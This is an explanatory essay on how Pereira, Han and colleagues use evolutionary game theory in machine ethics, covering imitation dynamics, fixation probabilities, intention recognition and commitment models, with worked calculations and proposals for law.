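# Evolutionary Game Theory in Machine Ethics and Its Implications for Law

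## What is machine ethics, and why does one line of it use evolutionary games?

Machine ethics is the study of how to enable artificial agents to make moral decisions, and of how to use computer models to understand morality itself. It is also called machine morality, artificial morality or computational ethics. Much of the work, by computer scientists and philosophers, concerns a single machine making a single decision, such as a care robot whose patient refuses a medicine. Luís Moniz Pereira, a computer scientist at the Universidade Nova de Lisboa, and The Anh Han, of Teesside University in England, study populations instead. With various co-authors, they simulate simple agents that play games with each other and imitate those that do well, to find out which capacities, such as recognising an intention or feeling guilt, let cooperation spread. They have used the results to make proposals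 about plea bargaining, the treatment of offenders and the regulation of AI developers.

### Building moral machines and understanding morality

Han and Pereira, in *Evolutionary Machine Ethics*, name two aims for machine ethics: to give agents a capacity for moral judgement, and to understand morality better by building and testing computer models of ethical theories. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found the same two aims when they surveyed the reasons researchers give for their work. Some researchers fear the harm that autonomous machines could do, while others expect to learn something about an ethical theory by trying to program it. Olson (2026) still opens *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* with both aims.

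A machine ethics program can be built to behave acceptably or to help people study morality, and it can do one without the other. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, describe EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medication and notifies an overseer when they refuse. Its designers have run it on a small humanoid robot. EthEl succeeds if it reminds and reports at the right moments, whether or not anyone learns about ethics from it. The philosopher Marcello Guarini, by contrast, trained neural networks on cases of killing and of letting die, then tested them on new cases, to probe a dispute over whether moral judgement needs general principles at all. A builder has to show that the machine behaves acceptably, while a modeller has to show that the model resembles what it represents, which is hard when the subject is human society.

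The evolutionary work belongs mainly on the modelling side. Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, and they excluded papers that simulate agents to see how ethics emerges, for instance with an evolutionary algorithm and no validation. Han and Pereira claim that their results bear on the design of moral machines. But their agents would rank low on the scale of the philosopher James Moor, who reserved the term "explicit ethical agent" for a machine that draws on moral knowledge or reasoning when it decides. An agent in one of these games follows a rule such as "cooperate if the other player has accepted an agreement", and only the researcher, who observes the population from outside, calls the outcome moral.

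*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the broader doubt that "machine ethics" may not be a consistent notion. On a weak reading, "having an ethics" means something nobody would ordinarily think sufficient. On a strong reading, machines are moral agents in their own right, and the term may describe nothing that yet exists. This doubt matters less to someone who uses programs only to understand morality than to someone who hopes to build a moral agent.

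### Top-down and bottom-up design

Anyone who programs a moral machine must decide where its morality will come from. In *Artificial Morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) sorted the answers into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches, and most later writers have kept these categories.

In top-down design, the programmer translates principles that people already hold into rules the machine can apply. Olson has done this with Kant's test of universal law. A plan, meaning an action together with its purpose, passes the test if the action would still achieve its purpose if everyone with that purpose did the same. A woman's plan to get travel money by falsely promising to repay it fails, since nobody would believe such promises if everyone short of money made them. Olson prefers a procedure of this kind to a list of forbidden acts, because a bare rule against harm would forbid a surgeon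 to cut into a willing patient. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) points out that top-down systems also have a practical advantage, since engineers have long experience in verifying programs that reason with explicit symbols.

Most researchers use "bottom-up design" to mean learning from data. The machine receives many cases labeled with the right answer and finds patterns in them, but those patterns may be the wrong ones or may fail on cases unlike those it has seen. Hybrid designs combine bottom-up and top-down methods. For example, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that learns through numerical rewards but has a separate module for explicit reasoning about norms.

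Pereira's group uses "bottom-up" for a different method. Without labelling any cases, the programmer sets up a population of agents that behave in different ways, lets them interact and copy one another, and watches which conduct becomes stable. Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021), in *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, defend this method against both rivals. They argue that consensus is not a reliable sign of what is right, so a model built on the most popular verdicts may perpetuate any mistakes in them. Their only objection to established theories, such as Kantian or egalitarian ones, is that applying them can be expected to worsen injustices in the making, and they give no example.

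The argument about consensus seems right, but it does not show that emergence does better, because a stable pattern of behaviour can also be bad. Olson reports a more general worry, that a purely bottom-up method infers what ought to be from what is. The simulations are also not purely bottom-up, because the modeller picks the game, the payoffs and the available behaviours, and decides beforehand that cooperation is the outcome worth measuring.

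### The individual and the collective realm

Pereira and Saptawijaya divide machine ethics into two realms. One is the individual realm, which concerns how a single agent deliberates. Their group studies it by writing logic programs, which derive conclusions from stated facts and rules. The group's first paper of this kind, in 2007, dealt with the trolley problem (may one divert a runaway trolley to save five people if doing so kills one?). Its program's conclusions matched the judgements that psychologists had collected from the public.

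The collective realm concerns how norms arise among many agents. Researchers study it with evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread in a population when agents copy those that earn higher payoffs. A strategy is a fixed rule that tells an agent what to do in each situation of a game. Han, Pereira and Francisco C. Santos, of the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, began publishing on this realm in 2011, with work on agents that can recognise intentions. Agents in such models usually have little or no cognition. The group gave some of them a capacity borrowed from the individual realm, often at the expense of some payoff, and compared the population with one that lacked it. Pereira and Saptawijaya hope eventually to model moral cognition inside the agents with the ingredients of their logic programs. An agent can swap one fixed strategy for another, but by their own account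 the two researchers had not yet let agents build new strategies out of features of old ones.

Pereira's *Machine Ethics: Evolutionary Teachings* connects ethics to evolution through two accounts of how morality arose. The cognitive scientist Nicolas Baumard hypothesizes that people came to depend on partners and those who dealt fairly attracted more of them, so cooperation gave rise to morals. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm starts from punishment. In his account, bands of armed hunters kept bullies in check, sometimes violently, and people who could restrain themselves did better in the long run and acquired a conscience. Baumard denies that new means of punishing free-riders (those who take the benefits of cooperation and contribute nothing) produced morality, while Boehm puts group punishment near its origin. Pereira does not choose between them, but expects simulations to help with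 such questions. That is a reasonable hope, since a modeller can remove punishment and leave partner choice unchanged, an experiment archaeologists cannot run on the past.

### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma the police hold two suspects, each of whom can stay silent or confess. Han and Pereira give these sentences, in years:

| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A 6, B 6 | A 10, B 2 |
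| A confesses | A 2, B 10 | A 8, B 8 |

Cooperating here means staying silent, which helps the other suspect rather than the police. If B stays silent, A serves 2 years by confessing instead of 6. If B confesses, A serves 8 instead of 10. Confessing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both serve 8 years when they could have served 6. A would do best to confess even if A knew for certain that B would stay silent, so the result does not depend on the suspects' uncertainty about each other, which is how Pereira, Han and Lopes explain it. For the players to cooperate, something has to change the payoffs, or they have to meet again.

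In the stag hunt, uncertainty really is the trouble. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Pereira, Santos and Lopes, in *AI Modelling of Counterfactual Thinking for Judicial Reasoning and Governance of Law*, use the following payoffs, given here for the hunter who chooses the row:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
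| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

A hunter should go for the stag if he expects his partner to do the same, and for the hare otherwise. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are stable outcomes, though everyone prefers the first. Against a partner equally likely to do either, hunting stag earns 2 on average and hunting hare earns 3, which makes hare what game theorists call the risk-dominant strategy. Stag becomes the better bet only when the chance that the partner will also hunt stag exceeds three in four. Assurance that the other player will cooperate would be enough to solve this game, but not the prisoner's dilemma. It therefore matters which game a real situation resembles, especially when the same authors treat plea bargaining, the setting of the prisoner's dilemma, as a stag hunt.

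The public goods game extends the problem to groups. Each of N members may contribute an amount c to a common pot. The pot is multiplied by a factor F and shared equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. With k contributors, each contributor earns kFc/N − c and everyone else earns kFc/N. When F lies between 1 and N, every contribution makes the group richer, but the contributor gets back only F/N of it. In their law chapter, Pereira and colleagues add a threshold M, so that nobody benefits if fewer than M members contribute. This turns the game into a stag hunt for many players. For example, take a group of four with c = 1, F = 2 and M = 3. If two others contribute, a member earns 0.5 by contributing and 0 by withholding, whereas without the threshold withholding would earn 1.

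| Others who contribute | Contribute, no threshold | Withhold, no threshold | Contribute, threshold 3 | Withhold, threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Without a threshold, withholding yields half a unit more than contributing in every row. With a threshold, contributing yields more in the third row, where exactly two others contribute and one more contribution produces the good. Pereira and colleagues note that international agreements requiring a minimum number of ratifications have this structure, and they also mention vaccination and climate policy.

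### Precursors and the research group

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited colleagues to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and played them against each other. Tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, won both of his tournaments. Han and Pereira recall this success but also point out that when one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the two begin retaliating in turn. Much of the group's work on apology starts from this problem.

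Philosophers, meanwhile, took the same game to be about morality. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a rational person does better by acquiring a disposition to cooperate with others who have it too. His former student Peter Danielson moved the argument into software in *Artificial Morality* (1992), setting programmed players with different dispositions against one another. Brian Skyrms replaced rational bargaining with evolution in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) and again in a 2004 book on the stag hunt. Pereira and colleagues cite both books when they call the stag hunt the prototype of a social contract, and they find instances of it in Rousseau, Hobbes and Hume. In Pereira's view, contract theorists described our moral capacity in detail but could not say why people act as if they had signed a contract that nobody signed, and evolution provides that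 explanation.

Pereira came to this work from logic programming. He wrote *Programming Machine Ethics* (2016) with Ari Saptawijaya, who has worked in Lisbon and at the Universitas Indonesia. He wrote *Machine Ethics: From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality* (2020) with António Barata Lopes, of Portugal's national agency for qualifications and vocational education. The book's subtitle gives the field's two aims in order. Tom Lenaerts, a computer scientist in Brussels, worked with Han, Pereira and Santos on several of the game models.

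To put guilt into a program, the group relies on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the part it plays in producing behaviour, whatever material it runs on. Han and Pereira trace the idea to Alan Turing. Physically different machines can run the same program, so different bodies, or a body and a computer, could realise the same mental state. On this view, an emotion can be modelled by what it does. An agent counts as guilty in the model if it gives up some of its own earnings after defecting and then behaves better. Han and Pereira do not claim that such agents have an inner life. They speak of modelling morality "sans emotions" and put the word "emotions" in quotation marks when they apply it to software.

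Functionalism is a modest assumption when it is used only to justify building models, but it gives less support for applying their results to people. Modelling guilt as a self-imposed fine captures only a small part of what guilt does, because guilt also moves people to confess, hide or avoid the person they hurt. Functionalism doesn't settle whether the missing parts would change the level of cooperation, which is an empirical question.

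The 2020 book and the models of guilt connected this work to law. Pereira and colleagues applied the stag hunt to joint plea bargains for co-defendants. They also applied the finding that guilt can spread and improve cooperation to training prisoners in counterfactual thinking, which means asking what would have happened if one had acted differently.

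## How does an evolutionary model of moral behaviour work?

An evolutionary model needs a game, a list of strategies for playing it and a rule by which agents change strategy. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the approach in 1973 to explain why fighting animals often hold back. In biology a payoff stands for offspring, and successful strategies spread by inheritance. Pereira, Han and their colleagues read a payoff as success that others notice, so strategies spread by social learning, which means imitating someone who earns more. An imitator only has to see how well someone else is doing. The mathematics is the same in both cases. Neither reading requires the players to analyse the game, as Traulsen and Hauert (2008) explain in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, a review of that mathematics.

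### Payoffs, imitation and mutation

Pereira and Santos (2019), in *Counterfactual thinking in cooperation dynamics*, describe a population of Z agents, of whom k cooperate and the rest defect. They assume the population is well mixed, meaning that every agent is equally likely to meet every other. For each value of k, the modeller calculates what a cooperator and a defector each earn on average. These averages change with k because a defector has more cooperators to exploit when k is higher. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, calls this dependence on the make-up of the population "frequency dependent selection".

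Next, a random agent compares its payoff with that of another random agent, the role model, and may copy the role model's strategy. The chance of copying follows the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a function in statistical physics:

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(payoff of role model − own payoff)))

If an agent and its role model earn the same, the agent copies the role model's strategy with probability 0.5. This probability rises towards 1 as the role model's advantage grows, but it never reaches 0 or 1, so agents sometimes copy a strategy that earns less. The intensity of selection, β, determines how much payoffs matter. If the role model earns 1.1 more, the agent copies it with probability 0.5 when β = 0, 0.53 when β = 0.1, 0.75 when β = 1, and almost 1 when β = 10.

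Imitation cannot bring back a strategy that nobody uses any more. Modellers therefore add mutation, which means that with a small probability μ, the agent picks a strategy at random instead of imitating. In a model of society, mutation represents people trying things out.

Pereira and Santos compute the gradient of selection to see where such a population is heading. This is the probability that the number of cooperators rises by one at the next step, minus the probability that it falls by one. In a prisoner's dilemma without mutation, the gradient is negative for every mixture of cooperators and defectors. For the threshold version of the public goods game, Pereira and Santos took groups of six from a population of 50 and required at least three contributors before anyone benefited. In this game, the number of contributors tends to fall when they are scarce. Above a critical number, it tends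 to rise until the population settles into a mixture of contributors and free-riders. Under social learning, the population rarely exceeded the critical number and spent most of its time with few contributors. Pereira and Santos use this result as the baseline for measuring counterfactual thinking.

### A worked example

The donation game is a simple prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, which is larger than c, and a defector pays and gives nothing. Take b = 1.9 and c = 1, with a population of Z = 20 and β = 0.1. The player who chooses the row earns:

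| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.9 | −1 |
| Defect | 1.9 | 0 |

Each agent has 19 possible partners. If k agents cooperate, a cooperator has k − 1 possible partners who cooperate, so its average payoff is 1.9(k − 1)/19 − 1, or 0.1(k − 1) − 1. A defector has k such partners, so it earns 0.1k on average. The defector therefore earns 1.1 more, whatever k is. It saves the cost of 1, and the other 0.1 arises because a cooperator cannot receive its own donation.

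A defector who looks at a cooperator therefore copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^0.11), about 0.473, and a cooperator who looks at a defector copies it with probability 0.527. With ten agents of each kind, there is a one in four chance of drawing a defector as the imitator and a cooperator as the role model, and the same chance of the reverse. The number of cooperators therefore rises with probability 0.118 and falls with probability 0.132, so the gradient is about −0.014. The number stays the same in roughly three steps out of four.

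This small bias adds up over many steps. Its cumulative effect appears in the fixation probability, the chance that a single newcomer's strategy ends up taking over the whole population. Traulsen and Hauert derive it as follows. Let φ(j) be the chance that cooperators eventually take over when there are j of them and no further mutations occur. Then φ(0) = 0 and φ(Z) = 1. In between, φ(j) must equal the average of the values it could have after the next step, weighted by their probabilities. Rearranging this condition gives

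φ(j + 1) − φ(j) = γ(j) × [φ(j) − φ(j − 1)]

where γ(j) is the probability of losing a cooperator divided by the probability of gaining one. Each increment is thus a multiple of the one before, and all the increments from φ(0) to φ(Z) must add up to 1. It follows that

φ(1) = 1 / [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)…γ(Z − 1)]

Under the Fermi rule, γ(j) is e raised to β times the defectors' advantage, which here is e^0.11, or about 1.116, for every j. The denominator is 1 + 1.116 + 1.116² + … + 1.116¹⁹, or about 69, so a lone cooperator takes over with probability 1/69, or 0.0145. For a lone defector, the ratio is e^−0.11, or about 0.896, which gives a denominator of 8.54 and a probability of 0.117. If payoffs had no influence, every ratio would be 1, the denominator would be 20, and any newcomer would take over with probability 0.05.

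The last step is to find the stationary distribution, the share of time that the population spends in each state over the long run. Suppose mutations are so rare that each newcomer's strategy has either taken over or died out before the next one appears. The population is then nearly always uniform, and only two states matter. Each new mutant turns an all-defecting population into an all-cooperating one with probability 0.0145, and does the opposite with probability 0.117. In the long run the switches in the two directions must balance:

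(time all-defecting) × 0.0145 = (time all-cooperating) × 0.117

The population therefore consists entirely of defectors about 89% of the time, since 0.117/(0.117 + 0.0145) ≈ 0.89. With more than two strategies, the modeller computes a fixation probability for every ordered pair of strategies and solves the same kind of balance for all the strategies at once.

During the other 11% of the time, defectors still earn 1.1 more than cooperators at every moment, and cooperators persist only because imitation is noisy and the population is small. The 89% figure is how common defection would be among 20 agents who play this game with these payoffs and revise their behaviour in this way. It does not predict how any actual society would behave or show whether the more common strategy is right. García and Traulsen (2025) acknowledge in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that simplifying limits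 such as rare mutation often have no direct relevance to the real world, but they value these limits because they allow comparisons between systems.

Getting from such a result to moral psychology takes a further step because these models deal with behaviour, as O'Connor (2019) points out in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*. A model in which altruistic acts spread does not show whether sympathy, fear of gossip or something else produces them, since any cause with the same effect on behaviour would give the same result. Researchers have to learn from psychology which traits people have and what those traits make them do. O'Connor concludes that models can help explain why a known trait evolved but are much less useful for predicting which traits will evolve.

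### Very large populations

As a population grows, chance matters less, and modellers can replace the random process with the replicator equation. If x is the share of agents who use a strategy, then

rate of change of x = x × (payoff of the strategy − average payoff in the population)

A strategy grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. In a very large population playing the donation game, a cooperator earns bx − c, a defector earns bx, and the average is bx − cx. The equation reduces to −cx(1 − x), which is negative for every mixture. Cooperators decline from any starting point and never recover, so the 11% disappears. The population need not be huge for this to happen. Raising Z from 20 to 100, with everything else unchanged, increases the share of time spent all-defecting from 89% to more than 99.99%.

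The equation only approximates the random process. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, derived the replicator equation from the Fermi rule by making the population very large and β very small. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) likewise finds that the process and the equation agree in form only under weak selection. With only two strategies, the discrepancy affects the speed of change but not its direction.

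### Risk dominance

Defection always earns more than cooperation in the donation game, whereas the outcome of the stag hunt depends on how many of the population hunt stag at the start. With the payoffs used earlier, the replicator equation has an unstable balance point where three quarters of the population hunt stag. If the share starts below that, the population moves towards everyone hunting hare, and if it starts above, towards everyone hunting stag.

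Hare is the risk-dominant strategy, meaning that it is the better choice against an opponent equally likely to play either strategy. The population also moves towards Hare from a larger range of starting points than towards the alternative. Traulsen and Hauert show that in a large population under the Fermi rule, the risk-dominant strategy of such a game has the higher fixation probability at any intensity of selection. When mutations are rare, the population therefore spends more of its time playing Hare.

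For 20 agents and β = 0.1, a lone stag hunter takes over with probability 0.008 and a lone hare hunter with probability 0.065, so everyone hunts hare about 89% of the time. Defection is equally common in the donation game, to the nearest percentage point. But in the stag hunt, once 16 of the 20 agents hunt stag, stag hunters earn more than hare hunters and imitation tends to keep the population there, so an outside push to that point could have a lasting effect. In the donation game, imitation would start to undo the same push at once, so policymakers need to know the game as well as how common each strategy is.

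A statement that evolution "favours" a strategy is also easy to misread. Traulsen and Hauert report that under weak selection in a large population, a lone newcomer in a coordination game has a better-than-chance probability of taking over only if its strategy starts to earn more than the alternative before a third of the population uses it. Risk dominance requires only that this happen before half the population uses it. If it happens at 40%, the strategy is risk-dominant and prevails in the long run, but a lone newcomer using it is less likely to take over than one whose strategy does not affect payoffs.

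### Sensitivity to β and μ

The 89% depends heavily on β, as a recalculation of the donation game with other values shows:

| β | Lone cooperator takes over | Lone defector takes over | Time all-defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.055 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.0145 | 0.117 | 89% |
| 1 | less than one in a billion | 0.667 | over 99.99% |

A value of β also has meaning only relative to the scale of the payoffs. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) notes that adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing, while multiplying every payoff by some factor has the same effect as multiplying β by it. Traulsen and colleagues add up an agent's payoffs over all its partners instead of averaging them, which changes the scale. In their prisoner's dilemma with 20 agents, cooperators have a reasonable chance only when selection is very weak,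 at β = 0.01. This is equivalent to β = 0.19 with averaged payoffs, nearly twice the value in the worked example.

The modeller usually gives every agent the same fixed β, though people surely differ in how closely they attend to payoffs. Marta Couto, Fernando Santos and Christian Hilbe have asked when evolution would favour less precise decisions. According to the Max Planck Society's *When noisy decision-making becomes a strategic advantage*, they found that high sensitivity to gains does not always lead to the best outcome. The modeller can also replace the Fermi rule, which *Universality of weak selection* (2010) treats as a special case of a general function that turns payoff differences into probabilities of imitation.

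Mutation pulls the result towards an even mixture. If μ were 1, agents would never imitate, and on average half of them would cooperate whatever the payoffs. The shortcut of considering only uniform populations requires a very small μ, and how small depends on the game. Where two strategies can coexist, the time until one dies out grows exponentially with the size of the population. In a large population, a new mutant would then almost always appear before either strategy died out, so the shortcut would misdescribe the process.

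### Networks and the list of strategies

People mostly deal with neighbours, colleagues and relatives, not with random members of a population. On a network, cooperators can form clusters in which they mainly meet each other. Exact formulas are hard to derive for such populations, so researchers usually use simulations.

Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2025), in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, tested the effects of the network and the list of strategies. Their agents play a donation game, but each may first signal an intention to cooperate. Signalling doesn't reduce an agent's payoff or commit it to cooperating. A strategy specifies whether to signal, how to treat those who signal and how to treat those who stay silent, which makes eight strategies. An earlier model by three of the researchers had only four. Six of the eight strategies also carry a payoff penalty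 for reasoning. The exceptions are to signal and always cooperate, and to stay silent and always defect.

Defectors mostly prevailed in a well-mixed population. On a square grid of 40,000 agents, each playing with its four nearest neighbours, cooperation was common as long as the dilemma was weak and the cost of reasoning was low. Song and colleagues measure the strength of the dilemma as c/(b − c). Cooperation stayed high up to a strength of about 0.3, which means the benefit had to be at least about 4.3 times the cost. In the worked example, the benefit is only 1.9 times the cost and the strength is 1.1, so this result gives no reason to expect that a grid would sustain cooperation there.

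With only the four original strategies, cooperation on the grid fell rapidly above a strength of 0.15. One of the missing strategies was what Song and colleagues call suspicious cooperation, in which an agent stays silent, defects against anyone who signals and cooperates with anyone who doesn't. This strategy looks perverse, and hardly anyone listing plausible strategies would have included it, but in mild dilemmas it kept a cycle going. Suspicious cooperators exploited unconditional cooperators and then lost ground to unconditional defectors. Agents who signalled and cooperated only with other signallers displaced the defectors, and were then replaced by unconditional cooperators, who save the reasoning cost.

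A short list of strategies can also exaggerate how much cooperation evolves. García and Traulsen examined a repeated prisoner's dilemma with three strategies: always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat. When they included every strategy that responds to the opponent's last move, the level of cooperation fell modestly but noticeably. Two of the three original strategies are cooperative, so the population would spend about two thirds of its time in a cooperative state even with β near zero, when payoffs have almost no influence. García and Traulsen accept small models but want modellers to check them against an unbiased list of strategies.

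A modeller who adds a moral capacity to a population needs to make the same check. If agents can make agreements, some of them must also be able to accept an agreement and then break it, or to wait for others to bear the cost of arranging one. Han reports that the group's models of agreements include both kinds of agent.

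## Do recognised intentions and prior agreements sustain cooperation?

An agent can protect itself from defectors by studying its partner's past behaviour, or by asking the partner to agree to a penalty for defecting. Han, Pereira and Santos published two models of intention recognition in 2011 and, with Tom Lenaerts, their main model of agreements in 2013. In all three, cooperation became more common when agents could recognise intentions or propose agreements. The model of agreements is simple enough to check by hand, and the group draws a lesson for contract law from it.

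### Inferring intentions from past moves

Both models of intention recognition use a repeated prisoner's dilemma with noise, meaning that players occasionally make moves they didn't intend. These mistakes set tit-for-tat players retaliating against each other. A well-known alternative, win-stay-lose-shift, repeats its last move if it gave a good payoff and switches otherwise. It recovers from mistakes better than tit-for-tat, but a constant defector can exploit it because it keeps returning to cooperation.

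Han, Pereira and Santos equate a player's intention with its strategy in *The Role of Intention Recognition in The Evolution of Cooperative Behavior*. Their recogniser distinguishes four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. It trains by playing every possible sequence of moves against each strategy, in games of five to ten rounds with 5% noise, to learn how often each strategy makes each move after each outcome. In a new game, it calculates how probable the partner's moves would be under each strategy and picks the strategy that makes them most probable. It then makes the move that earned more against that strategy in training. In tests, it identified the strategy correctly 82% of the time overall, ranging from 99.9% for constant defectors to 58% for win-stay-lose-shift.

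The recogniser defects against someone who always cooperates, because that is the most profitable response. In ten rounds without noise, with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, it cooperates twice and then defects eight times. It earns 18 and the cooperator loses 6, whereas two recognisers earn 9 each. Han and colleagues consider this an advantage, because unconditional cooperators who spread by chance would otherwise make it easier for defectors to invade. Still, it is strange for a moral capacity to identify well-meaning people in order to exploit them.

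In a population of 100 with β = 0.1, intention recognisers competed with unconditional cooperators and defectors. They always took over once the benefit was about 1.4 times the cost. Tit-for-tat needed a ratio of 2.1, and win-stay-lose-shift never took over, even at 2.4. Recognisers also won in a mixture of six strategies. When Han and colleagues removed them from that mixture, constant defectors won.

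The other model, by Han, Pereira and Santos, in *Intention Recognition Promotes The Emergence of Cooperation*, works with trust. The recogniser assumes that its own past conduct affects how far the partner trusts it, that trust affects the partner's intention, and that intention shows in the partner's moves. It links these assumptions in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with probabilities attached. The calculation reduces to a simple rule. Over the last M rounds, cooperate if

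s × (own cooperations − own defections) + (partner's cooperations − partner's defections) ≥ 0

The number s, between 0 and 1, measures how confidently the recogniser expects good conduct to be returned. With M = 2 and s = 0.2, if the recogniser has cooperated twice and the partner has defected once, the sum is 0.4 + 0, so the recogniser keeps cooperating where tit-for-tat would retaliate. After two defections the sum is 0.4 − 2, and the recogniser stops cooperating.

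Han and colleagues put each conditional strategy in a population of 100 with unconditional cooperators and defectors, in games averaging ten rounds. The population consisted entirely of the conditional strategy for these shares of the time:

| | Benefit/cost 2, β = 0.1, noise 1% | Benefit/cost 3, β = 1, noise 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Intention recogniser | 68% | 91% |
| Tit-for-tat | 54% | 10% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 4% | 0% |

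These results depend on which opponents the list includes. If a player alternates between cooperating and defecting, its last two moves always cancel out, so the recogniser with M = 2 never stops cooperating. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the alternating player averages 1.5 a round against a recogniser, while recognisers earn only 1 from each other. Two alternating players who cooperate and defect in the same rounds average 0.5 each, and a recogniser facing an alternating player averages 0. Without noise, alternating players would therefore displace these recognisers, whereas tit-for-tat would answer each defection by defecting. Han and colleagues point out that people often hide their intentions, but none of the strategies they tested does so.

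Neither model reduces recognisers' payoffs to account for the effort of remembering and calculating, though Han and Pereira report that recognisers also prevailed when this effort did reduce their payoffs. A more important limitation for law is that "intention" here means a general disposition to cooperate with a particular partner, while a criminal court usually asks what someone meant to do on one occasion.

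### The commitment model

Strangers who meet once have no past moves to study. For this case Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, let players make an agreement before a single prisoner's dilemma. Arranging it costs ε, and anyone who accepts and then defects owes the proposer compensation δ. The population contains five strategies:

- A proposer offers an agreement and pays ε if the other accepts. It then cooperates, but refuses to play if the other declines.
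- An unconditional cooperator accepts any agreement and always cooperates.
- A defector accepts no agreement and always defects.
- A faker accepts and then defects.
- A free-rider accepts and cooperates, but never proposes, and defects when nobody has proposed to it.

In the donation game, with benefit b and cost c, the player who chooses the row earns:

| | Proposer | Cooperator | Defector | Faker | Free-rider |
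|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | b − c − ε/2 | b − c − ε | 0 | δ − c − ε | b − c − ε |
| Cooperator | b − c | b − c | −c | −c | −c |
| Defector | 0 | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faker | b − δ | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free-rider | b − c | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two proposers meet, only one has to pay, so each pays ε/2 on average.

Proposers are risk-dominant over fakers if they earn more in total against one player of each kind:

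(b − c − ε/2) + (δ − c − ε) > (b − δ) + 0

This simplifies to δ > c + 3ε/4. For proposers and free-riders the comparison is

(b − c − ε/2) + (b − c − ε) > (b − c) + 0

which gives ε < 2(b − c)/3. Against defectors, proposers need only ε < 2(b − c), which the previous condition already guarantees. These are the conditions that Han and colleagues state. With b = 2 and c = 1, arranging the agreement must cost less than 0.67, and if it costs 0.25, compensation must exceed 1.19. The limit on ε grows with the net benefit of cooperating, which is why Han and Pereira think a contract makes sense for buying a house but not for sharing a cake.

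Proposers have no such protection against unconditional cooperators, who accept every agreement and leave the cost to others. Cooperators can therefore replace proposers. Defectors, fakers or free-riders then exploit the cooperators, and proposers replace the exploiters. Han and colleagues found this cycle in a population of 100 with b = 2, c = 1, δ = 4 and β = 0.1. When ε was low, the population still consisted of proposers most of the time.

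Compensation does not protect the proposer against a defector who declines the agreement. The proposer avoids losing c only because it can refuse to play, which an unconditional cooperator cannot do. The model therefore suits house buyers better than two suspects in police custody, who cannot refuse to play.

### Why more compensation stops helping

Han and colleagues found that beyond a certain level of δ, raising it further barely increased the share of proposers. Working through their model with b = 2, c = 1, ε = 0.25, β = 0.1, a population of 100 and rare mutations gives these approximate figures:

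| Compensation δ | Time spent all-proposing |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 44% |
| 1.5 | 56% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 8 | 70% |

The payoff table explains the pattern, since the compensation δ appears only where a proposer meets a faker. At δ = 2, a lone faker has about one chance in 40,000 of taking over a population of proposers, so a higher δ can prevent almost no further takeovers. A lone unconditional cooperator has about one chance in 50, and compensation does not affect that chance because cooperators never break an agreement. The small gains above δ = 2 arise because proposers replace a population of fakers faster.

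All these figures assume that a faker always pays the agreed sum, δ. If the proposer collects it only with probability p, Han and colleagues replace δ with pδ in the conditions. With ε = 0.25 and a one in four chance of collecting, δ would have to exceed 4.75, instead of the 1.19 required when payment is certain.

### Who pays for the agreement, and when

Free-riders become the main threat as ε rises. In a variant of the model, proposers ask the other player to pay half of ε and refuse to play otherwise. The same pairwise comparison now requires only ε < 2(b − c) and δ > c + ε/4. With b = 2 and c = 1, the limit on ε rises from 0.67 to 2.

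Sharing the cost makes cooperation possible at much higher costs, but that cooperation may hardly be worth having. If ε is 1.9, two players who share the cost each keep only 0.05 of the 1 that each gains by cooperating. Proposers who share the cost still pass the test, and a count of cooperative acts would be high despite the small gain.

The pairwise test also hides something about free-riders. A free-rider among proposers earns more than they do, since it never pays, and a proposer among free-riders earns more than they do, since they defect on one another. Each does better when rare, so the two can coexist, and the shortcut of considering only uniform populations misses such mixtures. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017), in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, used a method that includes them, together with a complete list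 of strategies for proposing, accepting and cooperating. In a very large population, their formula for the proposers' share of the mixture is

1 − (ε/2)/(b − c − ε/2)

With b − c = 1 and ε = 0.25, proposers make up 86%. At ε = 2(b − c)/3 they make up exactly half, so the condition derived above means that proposers outnumber free-riders.

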